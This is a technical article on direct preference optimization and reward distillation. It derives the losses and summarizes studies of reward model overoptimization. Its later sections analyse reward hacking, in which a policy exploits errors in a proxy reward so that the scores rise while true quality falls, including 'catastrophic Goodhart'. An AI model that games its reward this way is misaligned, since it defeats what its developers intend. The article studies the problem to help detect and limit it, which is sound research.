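# Distilling reward model scores into direct preference optimization

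## Direct preference optimization and the overoptimization problem

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model to human preferences using pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled to show which response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO drops the scoring model, but a family of later methods brings it back. These methods, known as reward distillation, keep most of DPO's mathematics but replace or supplement the better-or-worse labels with scores from a reward model. They do so partly because of a flaw in DPO's loss function and partly because of overoptimization, a wider problem that also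 affects RLHF.

### The objective and its exact solution

The older procedure begins with a model that has already learned to answer prompts from example answers. This is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training changes a copy of it, the policy $\pi$. Both are probability distributions, so that $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. A separate network, the explicit reward model, gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The best policy is then the one that maximizes

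$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its strength. KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy would seldom give. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

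The scores themselves come from comparisons. People look at two responses and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns those picks into rewards by assuming that

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula depends only on the margin, which is the first response's reward minus the second's. A margin of 0 means that judgments split evenly, a margin of 1 means that 73 percent favor the first response, and a margin of 3 means that 95 percent do. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the margins.

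The penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ to get $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

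Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying each probability by $e^r$ gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to $Z=2.15$, so the optimal policy has probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The response with the highest reward is not the most likely, because the reference policy rarely produces it. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead, its probability rises above 99.9 percent.

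Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible string. Developers therefore usually approximate $\pi^*$ with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the policy. This takes a lot of compute and is hard to tune.

### Reading the reward off the policy

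DPO starts from the same formula and turns it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the three-response case, the log ratios are $-0.77$, $0.23$ and $1.23$. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z = 0.77$, so the differences between them match the differences between the true rewards. Any policy therefore defines an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is correct up to a constant for each prompt. Bradley-Terry depends only on reward differences, so the constant drops out, along with the intractable sum in $Z$.

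Write $m_\pi$ for the implicit margin between the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$:

$$m_\pi=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m_\pi)$, averaged over the dataset. It is the usual loss for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's output. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a weight of $\sigma(-m_\pi)$. This weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the dispreferred response, and it shrinks as the margin grows.

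Rafailov and colleagues also prove that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that matches it up to the per-prompt constant, so the change of variables loses no generality. Training requires neither sampling from the policy nor reinforcement learning. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

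### Why one label per pair leaves no finite optimum

DPO and the older procedure share an optimum when Bradley-Terry holds and the loss uses the true preference probabilities. Datasets hold labels instead.

If a large crowd judged one pair and 80 percent preferred the first response, the average loss at margin $m$ would be $-0.8\log\sigma(m)-0.2\log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $m=\log 4\approx 1.39$. If only one person judges the pair and prefers the first response, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, because a preference probability of 1 corresponds, under Bradley-Terry, to an infinite gap in reward.

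In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that when one response is always preferred, the optimal policy gives the other probability zero, however strong the KL penalty. They also point out that a mild preference can easily look certain. If the true probability of preferring the first response is 0.8, three independent judges will all choose it about half the time, and with only one judge the preference always looks certain.

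DPO can also make the preferred response less likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for every response. Proposition 1 shows that, for any positive $\beta$, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred response's, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy, goes to infinity at every global minimum of the DPO loss. By Corollary 1, a policy is a global minimum exactly when it gives every dispreferred response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small.

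Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives the two responses in a pair equal probability. A policy that gives the preferred response probability 0.9 and the dispreferred one 0.1 has a loss of 0.105. A policy that gives them probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion, and puts the rest on responses that no one judged, has a loss of only about 0.000001, even though it almost never produces the preferred response. Changing $\beta$ alters how fast training approaches such a solution, as Fisch and colleagues note, but not the solution itself.

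In practice, training stops before the limit and a real network shares its parameters across responses, so the corollary describes the direction in which training pushes the policy more than where it ends up. Fisch and colleagues examine one case with shared parameters, a toy policy in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. Gradient descent on this policy lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability and moves probability toward strings that repeat the word that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. If "the cat sat quietly" is preferred to "the cat sat loudly", probability moves toward "quietly quietly quietly quietly". The preferred response's probability falls faster when the two responses are more alike, which makes early stopping difficult because a stopping point that suits distinct pairs is too late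 for similar ones.

The older procedure suffers less from this problem, even though its reward model minimizes the same kind of logistic loss on the same labels and so also has infinite ideal scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the reward model ends up underfitted in practice. Developers regularize it, so its scores stay finite and the policy that learns from them stays closer to the reference policy. Dropping the reward model removes this unintended limit on the policy. Their explanation already contains most of the argument for reward distillation.

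### One fixed margin for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had a different repair in mind, identity preference optimization (IPO). They changed the quantity that the policy maximizes, from reward to the probability that the policy's response beats one from the policy that generated the data, with the KL penalty as before. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its hold even when every label looks certain. Following the same route as DPO, they arrived at a squared error which, up to a constant factor, is

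$$\left(m_\pi-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The 1/2 comes from counting each pair in both orders, with a target of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. The loss is now lowest at a margin of 1/2, and exceeding that margin raises the loss as much as falling short by the same amount.

IPO removes the runaway margin but treats all labels alike. *C2-DPO* (2025) restates IPO as classification with a soft label of $\sigma(1/2)$, or about 62 percent, for every pair. A pair on which every reader would agree therefore gets the same label as one on which readers would be almost evenly split. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the resulting learning signal as too strong on hard pairs, whose true margin is below 1/2, and too weak on easy ones.

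A fixed margin can even leave a pair in the wrong order, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows formally. With $\beta=1$, meeting IPO's target multiplies the odds of the preferred response by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. If the reference policy favored the worse response ten to one, the trained policy still favors it about six to one at zero loss. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would reverse the order by multiplying the odds by 148, but it would also multiply the odds for every other pair by 148.

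IPO sets a constant target margin of 1/2 for each individual label. When responses recur in many comparisons, these targets average out, and the best margin between two responses becomes the difference between their average win rates against the data-generating policy. If each response appears only once in the dataset, there is no averaging and the target stays at 1/2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy.

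IPO has a second gap, which replacing 1/2 with a better number would not close. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. Both can fall while the margin stays exactly on target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the data-generating policy can produce every response the reference policy can and the loss averages over all pairs of those responses. A finite dataset does not meet this condition, and any probability the scored responses lose goes to unscored ones.

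### Overoptimization

A reward model is an estimate, so a policy trained against it will exploit its errors as well as learn from what it gets right. The reward that training optimizes is usually called the proxy reward, and a separate score or judgment that stands for what people want is called the gold reward. Overoptimization begins when the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

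Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against each proxy both by reinforcement learning with PPO and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

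Gold reward rose and then fell under both. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, so the fit also gives the distance at which to stop. They chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they tested it at $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the decline, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

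Two of their findings bear directly on DPO and its relatives. First, adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their hyperparameters, but it casts some doubt on the hope that $\beta$ alone will prevent overoptimization. Second, if the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It did fall in their experiments, so at least part of the proxy's error must be of some worse kind.

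The idea of overoptimization has to be adapted somewhat for DPO, which has no separate proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured optimization by KL divergence. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. As a substitute for gold reward, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

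All three losses gave hump-shaped curves of win rate against KL divergence. Runs with looser KL budgets peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which is some evidence that a finite target margin helps. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

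The 2024 study also tested whether a policy's accuracy at classifying held-out pairs with its implicit reward predicted the quality of its summaries. It hardly did for DPO and SLiC, and the weak correlation for IPO disappeared among models of the same size. Fitting the preference data well is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the loss constraining the policy too little. Their minimal example has two contradictory labels, $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $y_2$ over $y_1$, and a third response that no one judged. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, even if it puts nearly all its probability on the third response. When they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, even though IPO targets a finite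 margin.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) later refined both studies. It returned to Reddit summaries, used a gold reward model as the judge, and added capped importance weights to the loss. The model trained with the best cap won about 92 percent of comparisons against the dataset's preferred summaries, and it also had the highest KL divergence from the reference policy of the settings tried. So, at least on this task, that distance is not harmful in itself, and its effect depends on which responses gain probability.

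Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed between the policy and the reference policy. Past $K\approx\log M$, moving further from the reference policy brings no further gain and risks harm. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57 percent for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow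 growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. They optimized only by best-of-n and by reweighting samples from the reference policy, and list policy training as future work.

Fisch et al. proposed reintroducing the reward model by training the policy's implicit margins to match the reward model's. Because the reward model's scores are finite, every pair gets a finite target, which removes the infinite margins. Unlike IPO's target, this one can be large for an easy pair and small for a hard one. But Fisch et al. concede that a policy anchored to a single poor reward model can still degenerate, and the proxies in Gao's and Aouad's experiments were also reward models with finite, graded scores. It is therefore unclear whether a graded target reduces overoptimization or only moves the problem from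 the labels into the reward model that the policy copies.

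## The regression loss and the policy it produces

Reward distillation minimizes the squared error between the policy's implicit margins and the reward model's margins. Under strict conditions, the policy that minimizes this loss is also the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, given the same scores. A policy that fits a faulty reward model perfectly can still end up worse than it began.

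### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the same equation as DPO's, which the optimal policy satisfies for every response $y$:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

A developer with a reward model could try to enforce this equation directly, by scoring a response and penalizing the squared gap between the two sides. The obstacle is again $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute but which depends only on the prompt. Writing the equation for two responses to the same prompt and subtracting gives

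$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

because $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both equations and cancels. The right-hand side is the optimal policy's implicit margin. Putting the trainable policy's margin $m_\pi(y_1,y_2)$ in its place, squaring the difference, and averaging over a collection $\rho$ of prompts with two responses each gives the loss:

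$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-m_\pi(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

Each term in the loss requires two reward model scores and four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference policy. Only the policy's log-probabilities change during training, so a developer can compute the rest once in advance. Fisch and colleagues point out that scoring existing text is also much faster than generating new text, which online reinforcement learning must do throughout training.

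The loss doesn't use human preference labels. Swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ flips the sign of both margins and leaves the squared difference unchanged. The pairs can therefore come from any source, and the developer can use as many as it can score. The loss for each pair is also minimized at a finite margin. If the score margin is 2, the regression raises the implicit margin when it is below 2 and lowers it when it is above 2, whereas DPO raises it in both cases.

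If the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution, the pairwise loss amounts to a regression on single responses in which each prompt has its own free constant. The loss for a prompt equals twice the variance, across responses, of the gap between score and implicit reward. This variance is zero when the gap is the same for every response, as it is when the gap equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

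Three groups published this loss in 2024. Mao, Li and colleagues arrived at it in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (EMNLP 2024) by criticizing methods that learn only from the order of responses. They show that DPO, SLiC and the earlier ranking method RRHF all follow from one optimization problem with different penalty terms. Each derivation substitutes the formula for $r$ into a ranking loss, which removes $Z$ but also removes the reward, leaving only the order. For example, if two of three responses are nearly tied and the other is far ahead, a method that learns only from the order can leave the middle response closer to the best than to the worst. Subtracting the two equations instead removes $Z$ and keeps the rewards.

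Mao and colleagues' version of the loss divides each score margin by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. It exactly solves a slightly different objective, in which the KL penalty is stronger for prompts whose scores vary more. Fisch and colleagues credit Mao's group with discovering the loss independently. They also credit *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which derives the same loss with the current policy in place of the reference policy, so that the regression can be repeated on fresh samples.

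### When the minimum is the optimal policy

By Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues, a policy that minimizes the loss also maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, for any $\beta>0$, if four conditions hold. The reference policy must give every possible response a probability above zero. For every prompt, the pairs must cover every combination of two responses. The reward must be deterministic and finite for every response. The minimization must run over all policies, not only those a particular network can represent.

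The optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the margin equation for every pair, so its loss is zero, the minimum for a squared loss. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss on every covered pair, so its log-probabilities differ from those of $\pi^*$ by the same constant for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the constant is zero and the two policies are identical.

The argument uses coverage in its last step, where the probabilities must sum to 1 over responses that the loss has constrained. The theorem assumes more coverage than necessary, since a chain of pairs linking all the responses would fix the same ratios. For example, if the margins between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and between $y_2$ and $y_3$ are right, so is the margin between $y_1$ and $y_3$. The argument also assumes that $Z(x)$ is finite, which the theorem does not state explicitly. A limit on response length guarantees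 this because it leaves a finite number of responses. Without a limit, $Z(x)$ can diverge even when every score is finite, and then no optimal policy exists.

The theorem holds for any finite scores, whatever their source, and the minimizer is the best policy according to those scores. Fisch and colleagues state the result for the true reward $r^*$, but the proof does not depend on the reward being true. The Bradley-Terry model need not hold, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy because it is not needed after training.

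IPO is the case where every pair has the same margin. Fisch and colleagues obtain it by giving the preferred response a reward of 1 and the dispreferred response a reward of 0, which turns the loss into $(1-m_\pi)^2$. Doubling $\beta$ in IPO's loss changes its target from 1/2 to 1, so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. The correspondence with a reward function is exact when no response appears in more than one pair. A response that wins one comparison and loses another would need a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, which no single reward function can give.

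Fisch and colleagues show a consequence of that conflict in their Proposition 7. Suppose that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, that the reference policy gives all three the same probability, and that the target margin is 1. With only these two pairs, IPO fits both targets exactly and puts $y_3$ ahead of $y_1$ by 2. Adding a label for $y_3$ over $y_1$ should increase confidence in the order, since it is consistent with the other two. But its target is also 1, so the best fit to all three pairs reduces the gap from 2 to 1.33. With ten responses ranked in order, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the gap between the best and the worst from 9 to 1.8.

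The margins of a single reward model can't conflict like this, because the margin between $y_3$ and $y_1$ is the sum of the two smaller margins. A flexible enough policy can fit all of them at once. This consistency is an advantage over IPO whether or not the scores are accurate.

### A perfect fit to a wrong score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Before training, every implicit margin is zero while the true margins are 1, 1 and 2, so the average loss over the three pairs is 2. The loss reaches zero when each probability is proportional to the reference probability times $e^r$. These products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing them by their sum, 2.79, gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35.

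If the reward model makes one mistake and gives A, the worst response, a score of 3, the regression still reaches a loss of exactly zero.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Policy trained on true rewards | Faulty score | Policy trained on faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | 3 | 0.814 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | 1 | 0.066 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 2 | 0.120 |

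The proxy reward (the average score) rises from 2.20 to 2.75, while the true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.31. A developer who watched only the loss and the proxy reward would think training had succeeded. The KL divergence wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it is 0.24 for the policy trained on the faulty scores and 0.32 for the one trained on the true rewards. It is lower with the faulty scores because the mistake favors a response that the reference policy already gives half the time.

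In general, if the reward model scores a response too high by $e$, the response's weight before normalization is too large by a factor of

$$\exp(e/\beta).$$

In the example, $e$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, so A's weight is about 20 times what it should be. An error of 1 multiplies the weight by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by 22,026 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Only differences between errors matter, because an error that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount cancels along with $Z$.

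*GARDO* (2025), a study of image-generating diffusion models, derives the same ratio and attributes reward hacking to pairs that the proxy puts in the wrong order. If the reference model gives two samples equal probability, the trained model favors the one the proxy favors, even if it is worse. *GARDO* treats the proxy as reliable when it gets the order right, but with more than two responses, errors in the scores can lower the true reward even when the order is correct. If the reward model had scored A correctly and given B a score of 1.9 instead of 1, the order would be correct, but the policy would give B a probability of 0.50 and the true reward would be 1.25 instead of 1.35.

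Raising $\beta$ shrinks the effect of an error, but it shrinks the effect of correct scores too, since both pass through the same exponent. With A's faulty score, the true reward is 0.55 when $\beta$ is 3. It returns to 0.70 only in the limit where the policy doesn't move at all. The reason lies in an identity that holds for the exact solution, with $U$ for the score, $V$ for the true reward, and the covariance taken over the policy's own responses:

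$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(U,V).$$

Lowering $\beta$ therefore raises the true reward as long as scores and true rewards have positive covariance under the current policy. In the faulty example, this covariance is $-0.44$ under the reference policy, so lowering $\beta$ reduces the true reward from the start.

The covariance can also start positive and become negative, which produces overoptimization. An example has the same scores and true rewards, including the faulty score of 3 for A, but a reference policy that rarely gives the bad response, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40.

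| $\beta$ | Probability of A | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.01 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.99 | 1.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.56 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 3.00 | 0.004 |

The regression loss is zero in every trained row. At first the policy gains mostly by moving from B to C, which the reward model scores correctly, and later by moving to A. Exact regression onto the scores is enough to produce the same hump shape that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured with reinforcement learning, even though no algorithm searched for weaknesses in the proxy here. A real reward model may make smaller or rarer mistakes than this one, but replacing reinforcement learning with regression does not remove them.

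### Responses outside the scored pairs

Incorrect scores can do harm, as can pairs that leave out some responses, and each can do so without the other.

If the dataset in the first example contains only B and C, and the scores are the true rewards, the loss is zero whenever C is 1.81 times as probable as B, which is the reference ratio of 2 to 3 multiplied by $e$. The loss doesn't constrain the probability of A, so it can be zero both for a policy that never gives A, which has a true reward of 1.64, and for one that gives A 95 percent of the time, which has a true reward of 0.08. Which one training produces depends on the network, the optimizer, and when training stops.

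The proof of Theorem 1 shows that, on a set of responses linked by scored pairs, every minimizer of the loss equals the optimal policy multiplied by a constant. The constant can take any value that keeps the total probability at or below 1. If a prompt has only one scored pair, the loss fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. DPO and IPO also leave this constant undetermined.

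Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation avoids DPO's degenerate solution for a single pair. For a fixed probability of the preferred response, the best probability for the dispreferred one is finite and above zero, and it makes the policy's implied reward margin equal the reward model's score margin. With a margin of 3, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, the dispreferred response should be about a twentieth as likely as the preferred one. But the result takes the preferred response's probability as given, and the loss does nothing to keep it from falling. To address this, they add another penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference policy's responses and grows as the policy makes them less likely. In their experiments, this penalty reduced the fall in the probability of both responses, for distillation as well as for DPO.

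The extra penalty is necessary because the regression never computes the KL penalty in the original objective. In that objective, $\beta$ multiplies a KL divergence averaged over the policy's own responses, whereas in the loss it only sets the size of the log-probability ratios that correspond to a given score margin. The loss and the objective have the same solution when the training pairs cover all possible responses. With partial coverage, a policy can have zero loss even though training has neither controlled nor measured its KL divergence from the reference policy.

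Improving coverage tends to make score errors worse. Developers can score a wider range of responses without new human labels, but the reward model's errors are likely to be larger on responses that differ more from its training data. Scoring only a fixed set of typical responses keeps the scores accurate but leaves most other responses unconstrained.

### Where finite scores come from

Fisch and colleagues argue correctly that any real-valued reward model adds regularization, because its scores are finite. But finite scores rule out only an infinite ratio between the two responses' probabilities. At $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities, a margin of 5 makes the preferred response 148 times as likely as the other, and a margin of 10 makes it 22,026 times as likely.

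The size of the margin depends on how the reward model was trained. Like DPO's loss, the usual Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum when the data are separable, meaning that each pair has one label and the network can order every training pair correctly, because doubling all the scores then always lowers the loss. The loss is already close to zero at a margin of 5, so reward models with margins of 5 and 10 have almost the same loss, but they produce policies whose odds differ by a factor of 148.

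Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the distilled policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Training a reward model for longer can therefore act like lowering $\beta$ if it makes the scores larger. In the three-response example with A's faulty score, doubling all three scores raises A's probability from 0.81 to 0.94 and lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.11.

So the regularization comes from whatever keeps the reward model's margins moderate, which could be early stopping, a penalty on large weights, or the way the network generalizes across many pairs. The reward models' margins probably don't stay moderate simply because these models are trained less than the policies. Fisch and colleagues trained their reward models on 30,000 summary pairs for 3,000 steps in batches of 64, or about six passes through the data. They trained their policies for 10,000 steps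 in batches of 16, or about five passes, at a quarter of the reward models' learning rate. They also cite earlier findings that explicit reward models are more accurate and generalize better than the implicit ones that DPO learns, which would be a better reason to distill from them than the finiteness of their scores.

Mao and colleagues train their reward model with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They divide each margin by the standard deviation of the scores for its prompt, which removes the dependence on overall scale, but they set the penalty strength, which corresponds to $\beta$, to 0.05. Two responses whose scores are one standard deviation apart then have a target log ratio of 20, so the regression would have to multiply the odds between them by about 485 million. Such a target is hardly a restraint, although for long responses the change per token is small (0.2 over 100 tokens), and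 a short training run may never reach the target.

The range of the scores gives a more useful guarantee. If all the scores for a prompt lie within an interval of width $B$, the exact solution can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$, because $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest score. With $B=3$ and $\beta=1$ the limit is about 20, so a fault that the reference policy shows once in 10,000 responses can appear at most about 20 times in 10,000. With $B/\beta=20$ the limit is hundreds of millions, too large to offer any protection. The bound applies to the exact solution, so it also isn't guaranteed when the scored pairs leave out some responses.

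Distillation has a practical advantage over DPO because a developer can check the reward model's confidence against held-out labels and correct it before training the policy. If the model gives a group of pairs a margin of 3, people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 95 percent of the time. If they prefer it only 80 percent of the time, the margin should have been about 1.4.

### When a KL penalty fails to contain reward errors

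Even with full coverage and exact optimization, the KL penalty limits the damage from reward model errors only under certain conditions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) derives some of these conditions. It writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error, and examines how often the reference policy's responses reach extreme values of each. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises, and light-tailed otherwise.

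If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. That policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally gives a response with a very high score. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Raising the chance of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average score by more than 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the chance of scores above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003. The divergence keeps falling as the threshold rises. If the chance of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is light-tailed, the divergence would be 9.9 at a threshold of 1,000 and 10.0 at a million, and no threshold would bring it close to zero.

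With heavy tails and unlimited response length, $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the regression has no optimal policy to recover. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero also has a true utility close to the reference policy's. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the policy is no better than it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It isn't inevitable, since such policies are only one family among those that score highly. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the proxy reward both grow, which might allow the true utility to grow too. However, they consider catastrophic Goodhart likely when developers adjust $\beta$ automatically to hold the KL divergence at a fixed value.

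They also prove that overoptimization does not occur if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility has no upper limit. In that case, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models and 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling would score unusually high. A policy that gave the best string from this search in 1 percent of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search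 covered a tiny part of the space of strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

These measurements seem to conflict with the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models depend on utility, so that the responses with the largest errors are also poor. Their result requires the error to be independent of utility. It is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Suppose the true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 for utilities between $-1$ and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Almost every response that scores above 10 is then mediocre, because the probability of a utility above 10 is below one in $10^{23}$, while the probability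 of a mediocre response with a large enough error is about 4 in 10 million.

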